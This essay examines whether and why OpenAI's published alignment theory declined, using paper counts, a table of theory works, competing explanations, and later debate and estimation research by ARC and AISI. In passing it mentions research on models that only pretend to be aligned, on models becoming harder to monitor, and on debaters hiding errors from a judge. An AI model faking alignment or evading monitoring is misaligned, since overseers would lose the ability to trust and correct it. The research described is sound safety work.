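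Delaney replied that most of the missing papers lacked the search terms in their titles and that DeepMind's website did not link to them. He chose not to add them because correcting the list for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent. The same search could have missed OpenAI papers. Strauss and colleagues later drew on this list for their own data on OpenAI and Anthropic, so agreement between the two counts is not fully independent confirmation.

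### When the share rises and the number doesn't

Some comparisons use the share of a company's publications that are about safety. The language model Gemini sorted the 59 posts that OpenAI published on its research blog from 2016 to 2025 by title into safety, capabilities and other subjects, and the safety share was rising. Fifty-nine posts is a small sample for ten years, and the margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind overlapped or nearly did. The method also counts a post that reports a year's work the same as a brief announcement.

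The larger problem is that AI companies no longer publish most of their research on making language models more capable. If S is the number of safety papers and C is the number of all other papers, then

safety share = S / (S + C)

Suppose a company publishes 10 safety papers and 40 capabilities papers in one year, so 20% of its papers are on safety. A few years later it still publishes 10 safety papers, but it keeps most of its capabilities research private and publishes only 10 capabilities papers. The safety share is now 50%. If it had published 8 safety papers and 4 capabilities papers instead, the share would have risen to 67% even though the number of safety papers fell by a fifth.

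OpenAI published GPT-3's design in detail and withheld GPT-4's, so the share of its papers about safety could have risen through secrecy alone. Comparing companies by this share can also mislead, because DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its share without making it any less careful. Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of the companies' papers were about safety, compared with 12% of the universities', but some of that gap may come from capabilities papers the companies never released.

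### Papers per researcher

Total output can also fall while output per researcher rises. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16. If the 30 had published 15 papers a year and the remaining 16 published 12, the total would have fallen by a fifth, but output per researcher would have risen from 0.5 papers a year to 0.75. If the whole company had meanwhile grown from 1,000 people to 3,000, annual safety output per thousand employees would have dropped from 15 papers to 4.

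Outsiders benefit from the total number of papers, since they can use only published work. Papers per safety researcher would tend to fall if the company made publishing harder, and papers per employee would fall if it grew mostly in areas other than safety. Calculating papers per safety researcher for OpenAI requires knowing how many safety researchers it had each year, and the company has not published a consistent series.

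Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the forum post that Conmy commented on, ran into this difficulty when he compiled his *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*. He thought a smaller laboratory should get more credit for publishing the same amount of safety research, but found laboratory size too hard to measure. OpenAI's own figure for the growth in its researchers' safety hours in 2026 doesn't measure how many papers came out of that work.

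### Quality and unpublished work

Stein-Perlman had also planned to ask safety researchers to score each paper on his list, so that he could compare the quality of the companies' research. He gave up, mainly because he expected to struggle to find scorers, and he called the list unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt commented on the earlier post that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy". He thought safety research from outside the laboratories had probably done more good in total than research from inside them.

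Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI got a C overall, down from a C+ the previous winter, but its average score of 2.28 was only slightly below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The institute had also added indicators since the winter on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use, so the lower grade is not evidence that OpenAI's research got worse.

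OpenAI got a D+ on existential safety, which concerns the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Anthropic got the same grade, and the other seven companies scored lower. The grade covers technical safety research, company strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers, so a D+ could reflect a poor strategy more than poor research. But the reviewers did question two popular lines of research, interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring, arguing that "detection is not prevention". OpenAI has published a lot on chain-of-thought monitoring since 2025. If the reviewers are right, it could publish many more such papers without getting much closer to safe systems.

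All the publication counts leave out unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues gave several reasons why a company might keep safety research private. Attackers could use published details of a safeguard to defeat it, and competitors could use a safety technique that also makes models more capable. Researchers may also not want to write up their work. Delaney and colleagues thought that research on robustness was especially likely to stay unpublished. The amount of private research could therefore grow or shrink while the number of published papers stayed steady.

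### Growth outside OpenAI

Safety research has grown rapidly outside OpenAI. The three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 744 in 2025, though a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract and may have misclassified some. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. OpenAI researchers wrote or co-wrote 74 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers since 2019, compared with 107 for DeepMind and 51 for Anthropic. Most of the growth came from people with no known link to a specialized safety organization or funder. OpenAI could therefore have published more safety papers every year and still contributed a shrinking share of the field's work.

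These figures also depend heavily on definitions. Riedel and Deibel found 73 technical safety papers for 2019 in their 17 organizations alone, eight times as many as the conferences accepted that year, partly because they included preprints and journal articles. The different counts therefore cannot be combined into a continuous series from 2016 to 2026.

### A list of theory works

Since none of these counts separates OpenAI's alignment theory from the rest of its safety research, the table below applies a simple rule to some of its best-known candidates. A work counts if:

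- at least one author worked at OpenAI at the time
- it is public and written for other researchers
- its main contribution is an argument or proof about how to align systems more capable than people

A work can include experiments, but they can't be its main contribution. The list gives examples and is not complete. It leaves out researchers' personal blogs, where Christiano wrote a good deal of theory while he was at OpenAI.

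| Date | Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | *AI safety via debate* | Yes |
| October 2018 | *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | Yes, since the experiments only try out the proposal on toy problems |
| April 2019 | Irving's slides, *Safety at OpenAI* | Borderline: partly theory, but a talk |
| December 2020 | *Debate update*, on obfuscated arguments | Yes, though it is a forum post |
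| August 2022 | *Our approach to alignment research* | Borderline: a research plan |
| 2022 | *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Borderline: conceptual, but mostly about how alignment could fail |
| December 2023 | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Borderline: experiments on a question from theory |
| July 2024 | *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* | Borderline: experiments with a method from complexity theory |
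| 2025 | Position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability | Borderline: an argument, but about current reasoning models, with authors from across the industry |

Without the borderline cases, the list has three works from 2018 to 2020 and none in the six years since. Including them all gives four works in the first three years and five in the next six, a fall from about 1.3 a year to 0.8. One overlooked paper would noticeably change either result.

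OpenAI's safety research shifted from arguments worked out on paper to experiments on language models, and this shift is clearer than any change in the amount of work. Critics who say OpenAI gave up on theory are referring to this shift, so counting weak-to-strong generalization as theory obscures what they mean.

The last work that clearly counts appeared a month before Christiano left. Only a handful of people wrote the three works, so a few resignations were enough to end the series.

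The decline at OpenAI was larger than the loss to the field, because Christiano and Irving continued the work elsewhere. Theory is still rare at the big conferences, where only 27 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers were about agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act. But a count of conference papers misses the reports and forum posts in which theorists often publish, as Barnes and Christiano did in 2020.

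## Whether secrecy or changed priorities did more damage

Christiano and Irving kept producing theory after they left OpenAI, while the company almost stopped. Secrecy or changed priorities may explain this, but the theorists may also have left for unrelated reasons, or the whole field may have turned to experiments once language models became good enough to experiment on. We should expect different evidence under each explanation.

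| Explanation | Evidence to expect | Research likely to suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Finished papers that never came out; former staff who publish or describe them | Work that competitors could use |
| Changed priorities | Fewer staff, less computing power, projects nobody began | Work with no use in a product, such as theory |
| Personal reasons | Resignations the company regretted, then attempts to replace people | Any subject with only a handful of researchers |
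| A turn across the field | The same decline at rival companies and non-profits | Theory everywhere |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Christiano left because he wanted to do theory and thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. That reason is both personal and a comment on the company's priorities. But personal reasons can only explain why someone left, not why the company didn't find a successor. OpenAI brought in Scott Aaronson to work on theoretical foundations, but when it built its Superalignment team in 2023, it advertised for machine-learning experts.

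### Theory declined first

Secrecy about GPT-4 cannot have caused the decline in OpenAI's alignment theory, which began more than two years earlier. The last clear example of that theory, the post on obfuscated arguments, appeared in December 2020. OpenAI committed to an empirical approach in August 2022 and withheld GPT-4's details in March 2023. The complaints about publication review came later.

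Even if the secrecy began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 and accepted Microsoft's investment, it evidently didn't extend to theory at first. The company's researchers published the most serious known flaw in debate almost two years after the GPT-2 announcement. A theorist may have read the Charter's forecast of less publishing and left before it came true, but none appears to have given that as a reason.

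This is strong evidence about how the decline began, but it doesn't help to choose among the other three explanations or show whether secrecy later prevented a recovery. OpenAI had few theorists left by the time staff were complaining about review, so few theorists could have been among them.

### What the theorists did next

If OpenAI had been withholding finished theory, the researchers who wrote it would probably have published something similar soon after leaving. They could not simply have taken their drafts, which employers usually own, but companies have a harder time containing ideas. Aaronson, for example, lectured freely on the watermark that OpenAI shelved.

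Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) went in a new direction instead. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which followed ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, looked for a way of analysing neural networks that might be easier than interpretability or formal proof. It proposed using heuristic arguments, which give an estimate that further arguments can revise. ARC hoped these would help predict rare failures, but warned that this would not be straightforward.

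*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes the problem more precisely. Let M be a trained model, and let C be a second network that outputs 1 if M's response to an input x is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is the average of C(M(x)). Running the model on random inputs and counting the failures works badly when failures are very rare.

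ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of a better way. Suppose C reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and a study of the network's structure shows that they are independent. If each holds one time in a million, then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about three million.

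ARC's researchers generalized this into a conjecture they called the matching sampling principle. They proposed that if one can estimate something by running a network on k random inputs, one can estimate it at least as well, in about the same time, from a short explanation of the network's structure. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by k. With a variance of 0.25 and 10,000 inputs, the typical error is 0.005, which the structural method would have to match or beat. The explanation need not make sense to a person, because an algorithm will use it.

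By 2026 ARC could estimate the average output of a simple type of network with random weights without running it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which describes joint work with Christiano, reports that this was more accurate than sampling for wide networks. For trained models, which are much harder, ARC still needs a way to handle realistic inputs, such as those ChatGPT receives, and tools for spotting structure as a network learns it.

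ARC adopted its present goal only in 2025, four years after Christiano left OpenAI, and reported that the change sped up its progress. ARC also went against the trend in the field. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the team found that methods that look inside a network could beat naive sampling, then moved on to theory about simpler models.

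Irving's later research is closer to what he did at OpenAI. He joined the British government's AI safety institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), because, he wrote, coordination was important and under-resourced. He continued to work on debate there. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed new rules to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater knows where the mistake is.

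Under the old rules, Alice broke her claim into smaller ones and Bob had to find the false one. Now Bob only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither of them can find a fault in the estimates, Bob wins.

Alice might falsely argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob can give each half of the argument a 50% chance of being true. Alice can't tell which half is false either, so she has no better than even odds of picking an estimate that is too low. On average, she gains nothing by hiding the mistake. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that an honest Bob can win on average using an amount of computation comparable to Alice's.

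But Bob can also defeat an honest argument by doubting every claim slightly. If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true and he rates each at 99%, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore holds only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in these probabilities. Otherwise, the judge rejects her claim even if it is true.

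OpenAI was as free to work on this problem as anyone else. Its closest later studies, on CriticGPT and prover-verifier games, were experiments. Irving returned to the theory at DeepMind and then AISI, where he had the time and colleagues for it. This fits well with the explanation that OpenAI's priorities changed, and nothing in his or Christiano's later papers suggests that OpenAI had suppressed the research.

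### Other organizations

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it made publishing harder while it still employed theorists. The Financial Times reported the restrictions in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The laboratory had begun to hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several people that a paper was worth releasing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying of the work behind today's language models, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

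Some papers were never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research that showed Google's models performing worse or that examined weaknesses in OpenAI's. Research on a rival's weaknesses may well be safety research, so withholding it can do harm.

Yet about two months after the report, two DeepMind researchers published the new debate rules with Irving. One paper can't show how the laboratory treats theory in general, but competitors can't learn anything about Gemini, Google's leading model, from a proof about debate. DeepMind's restrictions seem to have fallen mainly on work with commercial value, as one would expect under the secrecy explanation, so they are a poor explanation for a loss of theory.

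Anthropic has the same commercial reasons for secrecy as OpenAI, but it publishes a great deal about safety. It wrote most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found from the three leading companies. In a count of its research posts from 2021 to 2025, the share on safety fell, but the count leaves out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many posts report experiments, for example on lie detection or on models that only pretend to be aligned.

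Anthropic therefore seems to have produced little theory, although it was keen to publish safety research and was founded partly over concern about safety. Secrecy does not easily explain this. It also counts against the simplest version of the priorities explanation, in which OpenAI dropped theory because it cared less about safety, since a company can care about safety and still prefer experiments to theory.

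The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the mathematics of ideal agents, had no product to protect, but in November 2018 it decided to keep most new results private unless there was a specific reason to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explained that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some results would be as harmless as interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and speeds nothing up. Others might resemble probability theory, which helped researchers invent image classifiers even though nobody needs it to run one. MIRI thought it could not tell in advance which kind it would find.

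MIRI also claimed that secrecy helped its researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy also saved them the time of explaining half-formed ideas. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

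These are the researchers' own impressions, and outsiders can't check them against work they haven't seen. But they show that theorists may choose secrecy and find it suits them. In 2024 MIRI moved away from technical research and towards policy and outreach. Delaney and colleagues quote its explanation that it had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". One reader, commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agreed that technical work could not keep pace with AI progress. MIRI made the change because it had lost faith in the work and thought time was short, though more outside criticism might have improved the research.

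Theory therefore lost ground at very different kinds of organization, which supports the idea that the field as a whole turned from theory to experiments. Irving's new non-profit, introduced in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, said in 2026 that no large organization in AI alignment focused on theory. But ARC kept going throughout. The turn explains why other companies made the same choice as OpenAI, and OpenAI helped cause the turn by producing the models that made experiments attractive.

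### Incentives

Delaney and colleagues partly avoided the problem of unpublished work by asking what companies gain from each kind of safety research, whether or not they publish it. They considered reputation, regulation and usefulness, but left out the values of staff and leaders.

RLHF does well on all three. It stops chatbots from insulting people, which protects a company's reputation. It may help the company obey laws on harmful content, and it makes the product better. Debate and amplification are too undeveloped to improve current systems, so they bring little benefit of any kind. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the methods that were ready to use "because pay-offs will be quicker and more likely". They thought honest AI as a whole would be valuable to companies, but called work on eliciting latent knowledge "very theoretical and pre-paradigmatic" and therefore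 less attractive. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that the idea made philosophical sense, but that it was hard to think of an experiment to run on current models.

Formal proofs of safety and the mathematics of agents fare worst. They attract little public attention, and no regulator can sensibly demand them. They are also unlikely to make near-term products more useful, and might lead to simpler, less capable systems. Interpretability isn't obviously profitable either, but impressive results help a company recruit engineers. Theoretical results could help recruit theorists, but that doesn't benefit a company that isn't looking for them.

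Delaney and colleagues' count of papers fits this analysis. Human feedback, the most commercially useful subject, had the most papers by far. If companies had mainly been holding back what rivals could use, human feedback should have been one of the smaller categories. Companies may have done far more of this work than they published, but their research priorities still explain the figures better than secrecy does.

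Delaney and colleagues' analysis is an imperfect guide. They doubted that companies would do much research on models deliberately trained to misbehave, because it brings bad publicity and possibly legal trouble. But OpenAI published such a study, on emergent misalignment, in 2025. Curious researchers and worried executives can evidently overcome weak incentives, so theory didn't have to disappear just because it lacked an obvious payoff.

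### Papers nobody started

The case for the secrecy explanation is stronger than the search for suppressed papers suggests. A theorist has no product or test score to show for a year's work and relies on other people to find mistakes. An earlier version of the paper on the new debate rules had an error in its main theorem because Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, of Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. If the paper had stayed inside one company, the error might not have been found.

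Former OpenAI staff rely on the same kind of help. ARC thanked Irving for comments on its 2026 results, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) thanks Beth Barnes and Jacob Hilton. ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimation methods. Resolution cites its founders' scientific standing as one reason it can attract first-rate theorists, and they could not have earned that standing with unpublished work.

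So a theorist may turn down a job at a secretive company, or drop a project there, without anyone ever refusing a paper. Even actual refusals might stay hidden. Suppose OpenAI had blocked ten theory papers, and each had a 10% chance of becoming public knowledge. The chance of outsiders hearing about none of them would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If each had a 30% chance of coming out, the figure would fall to about 3%. The silence of former staff is therefore good evidence against large-scale suppression only if suppressed work usually comes out. Confidentiality agreements make disclosure less likely.

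This argument makes it hard to rule secrecy out after 2023. But it depends on there being theorists who wanted to work at OpenAI and were put off by its rules, and nobody has identified any. The known theorists had left before the rules became strict. Miles Brundage did find the constraints too heavy, but he worked on policy. If fear of review had been the main obstacle, it should also have discouraged OpenAI's staff from writing up embarrassing experiments, yet they published several in 2025 and 2026.

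### When priorities decide what review allows

Publication review and research priorities are linked, because someone has to argue for a paper's release, and people spend that effort on work they value. OpenAI's chief scientist put his name to the November 2026 study that found its models would become harder to monitor, and it was published. Unwelcome findings about jobs could also embarrass the company, and its economists reportedly struggled to publish them. The economists had no senior scientist behind that work, and their head reported to the chief of global affairs.

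Review can also have most effect on research the company doesn't value. As a rough model, a researcher starts a project if

q × B + V > C

where q is the chance of being allowed to publish, B is what publication is worth to the researcher, V is what the company will reward even if the result stays private, and C is the cost in time and effort. Suppose B is 10 and C is 8. A theory project with a V of 1 goes ahead if publication is certain, since 11 is more than 8. If the chance of publication falls to 60%, the total is 7 and the researcher drops it. A project that improves ChatGPT might have a V of 6. Its total would still be 12, so it would go ahead under the same review.

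These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how secrecy might have ended work on a subject that changed priorities had already weakened. They also suggest that priorities would have mattered more than secrecy. Stricter review would have stopped little theoretical work if OpenAI had rewarded theory for its own sake, and few theorists would have published more under relaxed review if they still had no time, colleagues or prospects.

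For research that depends on OpenAI's models and data, such as outsiders' attempts to trace GPT-4's faults to its training, secrecy did more damage than any shortage of staff at OpenAI.

### Paying others to do theory

In February 2026 OpenAI came close to stating its priorities. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by AISI. The company said it devoted much of its own alignment effort to scalable methods, and that labs like it were well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. It wrote that "labs do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of research, and it wanted independent teams to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that might not fit any one organization's plans.

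That is a reasonable division of labour, since a theorist at a university doesn't need access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also gave a good reason for funding theory, which is that today's methods might stop working as AI becomes more capable. But in 2018 some of the leading people doing this work were on OpenAI's own staff. MIRI, which was hard to please, had singled out Christiano as a first-rate researcher tackling the core problems directly.

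Most theory research had left OpenAI five years before the grant, so the grant did not move it out. The money went to a fund that covers cognitive science as well as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, and OpenAI had no say in which projects the fund chose. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the fund totalled over £27 million and was already supporting 60 projects in eight countries. If the fund spent everything on those 60, the average would be about £450,000, and OpenAI's money would cover about twelve. The technology news site DIGIT called the £27 million a rounding error compared with what companies were spending on AI. OpenAI's grant was also smaller than the $10 million it had offered outside researchers in 2023, though that programme had not named theory among its topics.

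The funding may also have been a one-off. Capacity expected another round of grants later in 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely that year, though the institute plans other academic grants. Some of the institute's alignment researchers have left to found Resolution, where Irving is chief scientist, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with him. Built In Charlotte's job-board profile, *Resolution*, puts the non-profit's initial funding at $160 million, about 21 times OpenAI's grant, for theory and experiments.
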